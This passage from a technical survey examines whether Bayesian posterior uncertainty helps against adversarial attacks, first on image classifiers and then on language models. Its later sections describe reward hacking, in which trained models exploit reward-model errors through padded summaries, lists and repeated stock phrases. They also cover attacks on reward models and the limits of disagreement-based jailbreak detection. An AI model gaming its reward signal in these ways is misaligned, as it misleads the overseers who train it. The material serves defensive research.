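Here $Z_n(\mathcal{U})$ is the region's posterior probability before normalisation. If two regions fit equally well and have coefficients of 10 and 12, with 50,000 examples the first is about $50{,}000^2$, or 2.5 billion, times as probable, apart from constant factors. *Patterning* (2026) makes the same point about solutions with equal loss. The flatter region can be more probable even if it fits worse. With 1,000 examples, a coefficient lower by 2 outweighs an average loss higher by up to about 0.014.

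*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, a small project inspired by the research group Timaeus, explored the connection between the two subjects. The definition of $\lambda$ gives a reason to doubt that networks in high-volume regions are also harder to attack. The coefficient measures volume using the loss on the data, which doesn't depend on how the network behaves off the data. In the two-weight model, only $w_1$ affects this loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 both at $w_2 = 0$, where an attack through $x_2$ does nothing, and at $w_2 = 0.8$, where it flips the class.

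### What independent weights do to an unconstrained direction

When two inputs always move together, it is easy to calculate how much uncertainty VI loses by treating the weights as independent.

Take ten training inputs with $x_1 = x_2$, where the squared values of $x_1$ sum to 9.9. With noise of variance 0.1 and standard normal priors, the *precision matrix* of the posterior, the inverse of its covariance, is

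$$\Lambda = I + 99\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}100&99\\99&100\end{pmatrix}$$

The posterior precision matrix has eigenvalue 199 along (1, 1), so the posterior variance in that direction is 1/199, or about 0.005. Along (1, −1), the eigenvalue and the variance are both 1. The data tightly constrain the sum of the two weights but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior.

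An independent approximation can choose only a variance $s_i$ for each weight. Up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that VI minimises is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\Lambda_{ii}\,s_i - \log s_i\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii} = 0.01$ for both weights. The approximation then has variance 0.01 in every direction, including the unconstrained direction (1, −1), where the variance should be 1, so it loses 99% of the variance there.

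Suppose an attacker moves the input (0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, −0.2), raising one coordinate and lowering the other by the same amount. The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction.

| Posterior | Clean input (0.3, 0.3) | Attacked input (0.8, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.030 | 0.708 |
| Independent weights | 0.042 | 0.082 |

The attack raises the standard deviation 24-fold under the exact posterior but only doubles it under the approximation, and the doubling occurs solely because the attacked input is longer. When all the weights have the same variance, a linear model's uncertainty depends only on the length of the input.

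Making the approximation wider doesn't help. Using the true variance of each weight on its own, 0.50, instead of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation at the clean input to 0.30, ten times too high, and the attack would still only double it. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses how approximating correlated Gaussians with independent ones shrinks their variances. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that an independent approximation to a correlated distribution can't match both the variances of the individual weights and the diagonal of the precision matrix.

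The failure depends on whether the unconstrained direction lines up with a single weight. It does for a pixel that is always black in training, so the precision matrix has no off-diagonal entries for that weight and VI reproduces the prior exactly, an exception noted by Izmailov and colleagues. VI can therefore assign high uncertainty when a black corner pixel turns bright, but fail to do so when two neighbouring pixels that were always equal in training become unequal.

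#### Uncertainty where the data are

The approximation is also too wide along (1, 1), where the data are. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this holds generally for Bayesian linear regression with equal prior variances: averaged over the training inputs, the predictive variance under VI is at least as large as under the exact posterior. They also show that the ratios of VI variance to exact variance along the eigenvectors always average 1. Here the ratios are 1.99 and 0.01.

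Suppose the precision along the single data direction stays at 199, but that direction is spread evenly over 1,024 weights instead of two. Each diagonal entry of the precision matrix becomes $1 + 198/1024 = 1.19$, and each weight's VI variance becomes 0.84. The unconstrained directions now have nearly the right variance, but the variance along the data direction is 167 times too large. The model is therefore too uncertain about clean inputs, whereas with two weights it was too confident about attacked ones. In both cases, clean and attacked inputs get similar uncertainty, so a detector fails.

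Deep networks show signs of both problems. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a one-dimensional curve and found much wider uncertainty near the data with 512 units per layer than with 16. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves an extreme version for regression with one hidden layer, where the average prediction under VI converges to zero as the width grows, whatever the data, while the exact posterior converges to a sensible Gaussian process. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) traces the collapse towards the prior to symmetries in weight space. Fadel and colleagues found that IVON, a leading method for fitting independent Gaussians, learned almost the same variance for every weight of a network trained on CIFAR-10.

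### What the other approximations keep

The model with $x_1 = x_2$ is small enough to compare several methods exactly. In the table, one ensemble trains without weight decay from standard normal starting weights, and the other trains with weight decay until it converges.

| Method | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.005 | 1 |
| Laplace, full covariance | 0.005 | 1 |
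| Laplace or VI, independent weights | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *VIKING* | 0.005 | 1 |
| Null-space posterior | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

*VIKING* splits weight space into the directions that change the fit to the training data and those that don't, and learns one width for each group. These two widths are enough to recover the exact posterior here. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* uses a *null-space posterior*, which, like *Bayes without Underfitting*, allows only weight changes that leave the fit unchanged. The null-space posterior gives these changes a variance of one.

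Both methods need to separate the two groups without storing a matrix. *VIKING* draws a random change to the weights, $\varepsilon$, and removes the part that would alter the loss on any training example. If the rows of $J$ are the loss gradients of the individual examples, what remains is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{null}} = \varepsilon - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} J\varepsilon$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ has one row per training example instead of one per weight, and an iterative solver only has to multiply by it.

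A sharp division into two groups can misplace directions that the data constrain weakly. When $x_2$ takes the values ±0.1 in the two-weight model, the exact posterior variance of $w_2$ is 0.5. The null-space posterior gives $w_2$ zero variance because it affects the fit. *VIKING* has to give $w_2$ the same variance as $w_1$, and the best shared value is 0.02. The effect should be milder in a network with far more weights than training images. With 50,000 images, at least 99.5% of the directions in a ResNet-18 satisfy every constraint from the loss gradients. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for the null-space posterior, but those inputs do not come from an attacker.

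#### Ensembles, SWAG and dropout

In this linear model, an ensemble trained without weight decay has the same variances as the null-space posterior, because its members keep their random initial spread along (1, −1). Weight decay removes that spread. Real ensembles fall in between, depending on how long they train. An ensemble's uncertainty away from the data therefore reflects the initialisation and training schedule as much as any prior. Ensembles improve on a single Gaussian in that their members can reach different modes.

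SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through near the end, and these hardly vary along an unconstrained direction. In the original two-weight model, with the learning rate and weight decay used earlier, $w_2$ falls from 0.8 to 0.76 over 1,000 steps. SWAG would fit a Gaussian with a mean of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, whereas the exact posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian would be narrow around a value that came from the random start. If training has already pulled $w_2$ to zero, the Gaussian is just as narrow, but the weight does no harm.

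Izmailov and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo dropout starts from a network that is approximately a MAP estimate. If training has brought an off-data weight to zero, dropout can't produce disagreement through it. If the weight is still at 0.8, dropout does produce disagreement, but the amount depends on the weight's value and the dropout rate, not on how much the data constrain it.

#### Low-rank posteriors

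Touré and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight matrix as a product $W = AB^\top$ of two thin matrices with $r$ columns, and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of $A$ and $B$. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and $r = 8$, this cuts the number of uncertain quantities from 262,144 to 8,192. Matrices of this form have zero volume in weight space, so the posterior over $W$ has no density in the usual sense.

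Weights that share a column of $A$ or $B$ become correlated, which independent weights can't be. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, however, the correlation goes the wrong way. The exact posterior has a correlation of −0.99 between the two weights, because raising one means lowering the other. With independent factors, the covariance between one unit's weights on inputs 1 and 2 is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathrm{Var}[A_k]\;\mathbb{E}[B_{1k}]\;\mathbb{E}[B_{2k}]$$

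Two inputs that are always equal tend to have equal average factors, which makes every term positive. The factors in $B$ also have the original problem, because the data fix the sum $B_{1k} + B_{2k}$, so independent Gaussians remove most of the uncertainty in the difference.

The low-rank BNN still did well on ordinary shifts. Touré and Stephens trained networks to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify newborn patients. The low-rank BNN had an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for VI with independent weights and 0.738 for an ensemble of five. It used 88% fewer parameters than the ensemble, but the ensemble predicted adult deaths better. When networks trained on air-pollution data from Beijing had to identify data from Guangzhou, the AUCs were 0.710 for the low-rank BNN, 0.492 for VI and 0.730 for the ensemble. A change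 of hospital ward shifts the data in many ways at once, so it doesn't test the narrow directions that an attacker could choose.

### Cheaper sampling

Sampling has become much cheaper since the HMC experiments of 2021. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, starting from a trained network, it now takes about as long as the training did, where earlier methods took 10 or 100 times as long. They collect results for networks far larger than the ResNet-20:

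| Network | Weights | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (ensemble) | 91% |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% (ensemble) | 77% |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |

On a small regression task, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

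*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) presents a sampler that starts each chain from a member of a deep ensemble and uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes a benchmark set-up in which each chain takes 60,000 full-batch steps and yields 1,000 draws. HMC took more than 60,000 steps for a single draw from the ResNet-20, but the benchmark networks have only about 700 weights. The 2026 paper also tests versions that compute each gradient on 256 examples. On a training set the size of CIFAR-10, this would cut the computation per step by a factor of almost 200, but it adds noise that can distort the distribution being sampled.

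Many of these samplers also drop HMC's accept-or-reject stage, which would correct for such errors. Sommer and Rügamer defend this choice because the correction rejects most moves in large networks, and because they consider a poor starting point or too few draws a bigger source of error than the steps themselves.

They also say that a chain's path stays local in high dimensions. That may be good enough for accuracy and calibration, but for a robustness experiment we need to know whether the chain has moved a full prior width along the unconstrained directions. We could check this with little compute by comparing the spread of the sampled first-layer weights with the prior along input directions that have little variance. The results that Sommer and Rügamer collect do not include robust accuracy.

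Using the samples still takes a lot of computation. By their estimate, a prediction from a modern sampled BNN can take up to 1,000 times as much as one from a single network. Attacking the BNN also takes more computation, but 40 steps of PGD against 1,000 networks requires only 40,000 gradient computations per image, which is not a serious barrier.

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) uses a continuous-time sampler that works with *spike-and-slab* priors, which give each weight a chance of being exactly zero. A weight that the data don't constrain keeps its prior. If that prior puts 90% of its probability on zero, nine in ten sampled networks will give no weight to a pixel that was always black in training. The benefit is smaller for pixels that were always equal to each other, because a sparse network may put all its weight on one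 of them, and an attacker can then change that pixel alone.

### Cold posteriors

If exact Bayesian inference were the best way to use the data, making the posterior artificially narrow should make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported the opposite. Their sampled posteriors predicted worse than simpler methods, and they did better with a *cold posterior*, which raises the posterior density to a power:

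$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[\,p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

Later work has found causes for the effect other than a failure of Bayes' rule. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues saw little sign of it with HMC and attributed most of it to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Sommer and Rügamer also point to the choice of likelihood. Odgers and colleagues offer an explanation that requires neither. They argue that VI is too uncertain near the data and that cooling reduces this uncertainty. In the example with $x_1 = x_2$, a temperature of 0.5 gives VI the right variance along (1, 1), but it would need a temperature of 100 along (1, −1), so no single temperature corrects the predictions on both clean and attacked inputs.

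Cooling also narrows the exact posterior in unconstrained directions, since it applies to the prior as well. A *tempered* posterior raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and leaves the prior alone. At a temperature of 0.01, the variances in the same example are:

| Posterior | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.005 | 1 |
| Cold | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Tempered | 0.00005 | 1 |

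The difference matters for both robustness and detection. A cold posterior makes each sampled network less sensitive to off-data changes, much as a narrower prior would. In a linear model, it divides every standard deviation by the same factor, so a detector still ranks inputs in the same order. Tempering leaves each sampled network as easy to attack through off-data directions as before, but increases the contrast in uncertainty between clean and attacked inputs. Papers that report a gain from "temperature" therefore need to specify whether they used a cold posterior or tempering.

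Izmailov and colleagues' results on corrupted images match this prediction for a cold posterior. A temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise, where off-data weights reduce accuracy most. It lowered accuracy for brightness and stripes on MNIST, and did not significantly improve accuracy on average.

### Would a better posterior be more robust?

More accurate inference brings the approximate posterior closer to the one defined by the prior and likelihood, including any flaws in them. HMC did worse than VI on noisy digits because it sampled the off-data weights correctly. If the prior on those weights is too wide, a better sampler will draw more networks with large off-data weights.

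An exact posterior also can't help where the data determine the weights. In the earlier example with 100 small weights, the posterior was exact, and the attack still moved the output by a hundred standard deviations. A cruder approximation would have shown more disagreement, but only because it would have been too uncertain about everything.

Detection is the strongest reason to want better inference. An exact posterior preserves the 24-fold rise in uncertainty, which shrinks to a doubling when the weights are approximated as independent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, HMC detected attacks somewhat better than methods that need less computation. That advantage disappears if the attacker can reach a wrong answer without leaving the directions in which the data vary. The experiments on shared features suggest that an attacker usually can at the standard perturbation budget on CIFAR-10.

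Better inference might help more with an adversarial likelihood, because that likelihood makes networks with fragile features less probable. But it would take far more computation, since HMC would need to find the worst perturbation of every training image before each gradient step. Using ten steps of PGD for each search would increase the passes for a ResNet-20 from 60 million to about 660 million. PGD also finds only an approximate worst case, which can change abruptly as the weights change, so HMC's correction for step errors would no longer guarantee samples from the intended posterior.

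## Does posterior uncertainty help protect language models?

HMC requires far too much computation for a language model with billions of weights, so researchers who want posterior uncertainty compute it for a small part of the model. Using this uncertainty improves calibration when fine-tuning data are scarce. Evidence that it helps against an adversary comes mainly from *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers during training. In that setting, researchers can use uncertainty to detect errors that differ between sampled models, but not errors the models share.

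### What changes from images to text

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel. They have to search through combinations of words, and gradients guide that search poorly. The attack also isn't limited to a small norm, since the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt. A successful attack produces a harmful or manipulated answer instead of a wrong label, and people can disagree about which answers count. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that most studies use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

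Several tools from image research work less well for language models. Prompts have no epsilon-ball, so it is unclear which set of them a certificate should cover. Raising the attack budget until the model breaks is also a less reliable check than it is for images. Schwinn and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, automated attacks often failed even against undefended language models, while people succeeded by hand. A defence may therefore survive an automated attack only because the attack was weak.

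### A posterior over a few added weights

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model without changing its original weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weight matrix $W_0$, so that an input $x$ produces

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

With rank-8 matrices, training a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs adjusts 65,536 added weights instead of the original 16.8 million. A Bayesian adapter puts a posterior on only the added weights.

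Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter. BLoB instead learns a separate Gaussian for each entry of the adapter matrix $A$ during fine-tuning. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds noise to a trained adapter, using the largest single noise scale that doesn't lose too much accuracy on a reference dataset.

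In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report cutting calibration error by up to 84%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Their models had 7 to 30 billion weights, and training took about 1.2 times the computing resources of ordinary LoRA.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, reports less encouraging results. On a standard question-answering test, *temperature scaling*, which adjusts an ordinary model's confidence with one number fitted on validation data, was competitive with BLoB and the training-free method. The paper attributes this to the usual test sets, because fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on some of them. On one set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Bayesian adapters helped when training sets were small, but the advantage disappeared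 as the sets grew.

Better calibration also does not necessarily improve detection. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling raises or lowers the confidence of every prediction but keeps inputs in the same order of confidence. It can therefore remove all of a model's average overconfidence without changing the AUC of a detector that relies on that confidence.

Samplawski and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to medical images, and by changing the question set or the notation of logic problems. On the noisiest images, most Bayesian adapters were more uncertain about their mistakes than ordinary fine-tuned models, though temperature scaling again did about as well. None of these tests included an attacker searching for confident mistakes, so they can't show whether the models would remain uncertain about their mistakes under attack.

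There are reasons to doubt that it would. Every sampled model has the same $W_0$, so the posterior contains no uncertainty about anything the model learned before fine-tuning. Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs classifier had the same limitation. Also, if every entry of $A$ has independent noise of the same size, the size of the noise in $Ax$ depends only on the length of $x$, not on whether $x$ resembles the training data, as in the linear model with equal variances. Any extra disagreement between sampled models on unusual prompts then has to come from how later layers amplify the noise.

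### Optimising against a reward model

To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model learns a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Developers then use the score to improve a language model's answers. In *best-of-n sampling*, they sample $n$ answers from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model's weights so that it writes higher-scoring answers. Both procedures search for inputs that the reward model scores highly, much as PGD searches for images with high loss, and both can find answers whose scores overstate their quality. This is called *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*. The nearest thing to a perturbation budget is a penalty that keeps the language model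 close to its starting point.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of overoptimisation. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, an overoptimised model repeated phrases about ensuring quality and compliance. The reward model scored the answer at 7.1, while a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it at −0.9.

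#### Ensembles that worked

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained network, varying only the random initialization of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Most of their experiments used reward models with 44 million weights and a language model with 1.4 billion. A gold model with 7 billion weights labelled the training data and scored the results. In some runs, 25% of the training labels were flipped to imitate human disagreement.

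The ensembles combined the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty showed none.

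Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalising variance reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

#### Ensembles on human preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on the two human-preference tasks, so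 the preference data had left much of their behaviour undetermined.

For summaries of online posts, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best-of-n answer to one from the starting model.

| Reward used to choose the answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining added more than varying the fine-tuning did. This is a limitation for Bayesian adapters, which vary only the weights added after pretraining.

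Even the better ensembles allowed reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against them, summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original post. A chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. A model trained to write factually consistent summaries learned to write short ones with few numbers.

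The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the same gold model provided the labels and scored the results, and the added errors were random. Human preferences, however, can contain consistent biases, which all the reward models learn.

#### A posterior in place of an ensemble

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with 70 million weights. This gives each answer's score a Gaussian distribution, with the ordinary score as its mean and a variance $\Lambda$ that should increase with distance from the training data. Averaging over the posterior therefore leaves the score unchanged, so any benefit has to come from subtracting a penalty proportional to $\Lambda$ or its square root.

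They tested the method with best-of-$n$ sampling on 1,000 prompts. The single model's gold score started to fall when $n$ was large, and the penalty improved the score considerably. An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member helped further. Unlike the calibration benchmarks, this test applies real optimisation pressure. But best-of-$n$ sampling only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, so it is a much weaker search than reinforcement learning.

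Others have looked for designs that need less compute or are more flexible. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and reports gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over the reward from a few demonstrations.

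### Why shared errors go unflagged

Suppose five reward models score a bad answer that deserves −3. Consider two cases: one in which only one model gives it a low score, and one in which none does.

| Rule | Scores 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | Scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1 | 2 |
| Minimum | −3 | 2 |

The choice of rule matters only if someone dissents. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

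$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the distribution of possible rewards. The result approaches the mean reward when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is near zero. If the distribution is Gaussian, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The formula's accuracy depends on how well the distribution is estimated, and five models give a poor estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the variance estimate at about 71%.

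More models would fix that problem but not the one in the table's last column. Write each model's error on an answer as $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all the models and the $e_i$ are independent with variance $\tau^2$. The mean of $n$ models has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

With $b = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, this is 4.2 for five models and 4.01 for a hundred. Disagreement between the models measures $\tau$, whatever the value of $b$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for the trained language model. As the ensemble grows, the language model's true reward approaches that of a model trained on the reward models' expected score, including any bias in that score.

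Training a language model on a penalised reward also favours errors that the reward models share, because the language model maximises the score minus a multiple of the uncertainty. This moves it away from answers on which the reward models disagree and towards those they all overrate. An adaptive attack on a BNN involves the same kind of search.

Some of these errors resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers. People preferred slightly longer summaries, so length was a useful predictor that every reward model was likely to learn. Training against these models then produced summaries far longer than any in the data. A better approximation to the posterior wouldn't help much, because the data do support the preference for length. Lists are harder to explain this way, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward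 models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, where ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty.

### Using disagreement to find failures

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack a target reward model by writing answers that the target scores highly and a second reward model scores low. For three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs compared. The targets were single networks without a posterior, so the study didn't test Bayesian uncertainty as a defence.

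Disagreement between two reward models was informative mainly on the attack's answers, where its correlation with quality was −0.70. On ordinary answers the correlation was almost zero (−0.05), so penalising disagreement there mostly adds noise. Part of the stronger correlation may come from the search itself, which favoured answers that the second model scored low, and that score is also a measure of quality.

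Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad ones. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and reinforcement learning could run two to three times as long before performance fell. In their comparison, the retrained reward model did as well as or better than ensembles that used the mean or a penalty for disagreement. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. As with images, training on attacks helped more than uncertainty alone. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate.

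### Varied answers are not disagreement among weights

Asking a language model the same question ten times and measuring how much the answers vary requires only one set of weights. Answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, so a useful measure has to group them by meaning first. In the entropy decomposition, this method estimates the entropy of one network's predictions but not the mutual information, which requires several sets of weights.

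Suppose two models sampled from the posterior each refuse a borderline request half the time. Repeated answers from either model will vary, even though the models agree on the probability of refusal. If one model always refuses and the other always complies, each model's answers will be consistent, and only comparing the two models reveals the uncertainty. If a manipulated prompt makes every sampled model comply every time, neither variation in one model's answers nor disagreement between models will give a warning.

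A system could use either measure to flag harmful prompts, then refuse the uncertain cases or send them to a stricter check. But both measure unfamiliarity rather than harm, so they may flag a harmless request in a rare language and miss a plainly worded harmful one. Rare attacks and repeated attempts also cause problems here, as they do for image detectors, and an attacker who can rephrase a prompt without limit has more chances to find one that passes.

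### A bound on the remaining jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a theoretical guarantee in its research agenda. AISI's *Learning Theory* page includes a "PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability" among questions for which it knows of no prior work. (A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.)

PAC-Bayes bounds assume that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, but a jailbreaker deliberately chooses prompts unlike the ones developers tested. A bound for language models would also need a set of attacks to replace the epsilon-ball and a way to prove that none of them works on the training prompts.

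The number of weights is another obstacle to a useful bound. If fine-tuning narrows the distribution over each of the 65,536 weights in the example adapter to a tenth of its prior width, the divergence term is about 118,000. With 50,000 training prompts, the bound allows the jailbreak probability to exceed its training value by more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound would be useful only if safety training constrained far fewer directions or used far more prompts.
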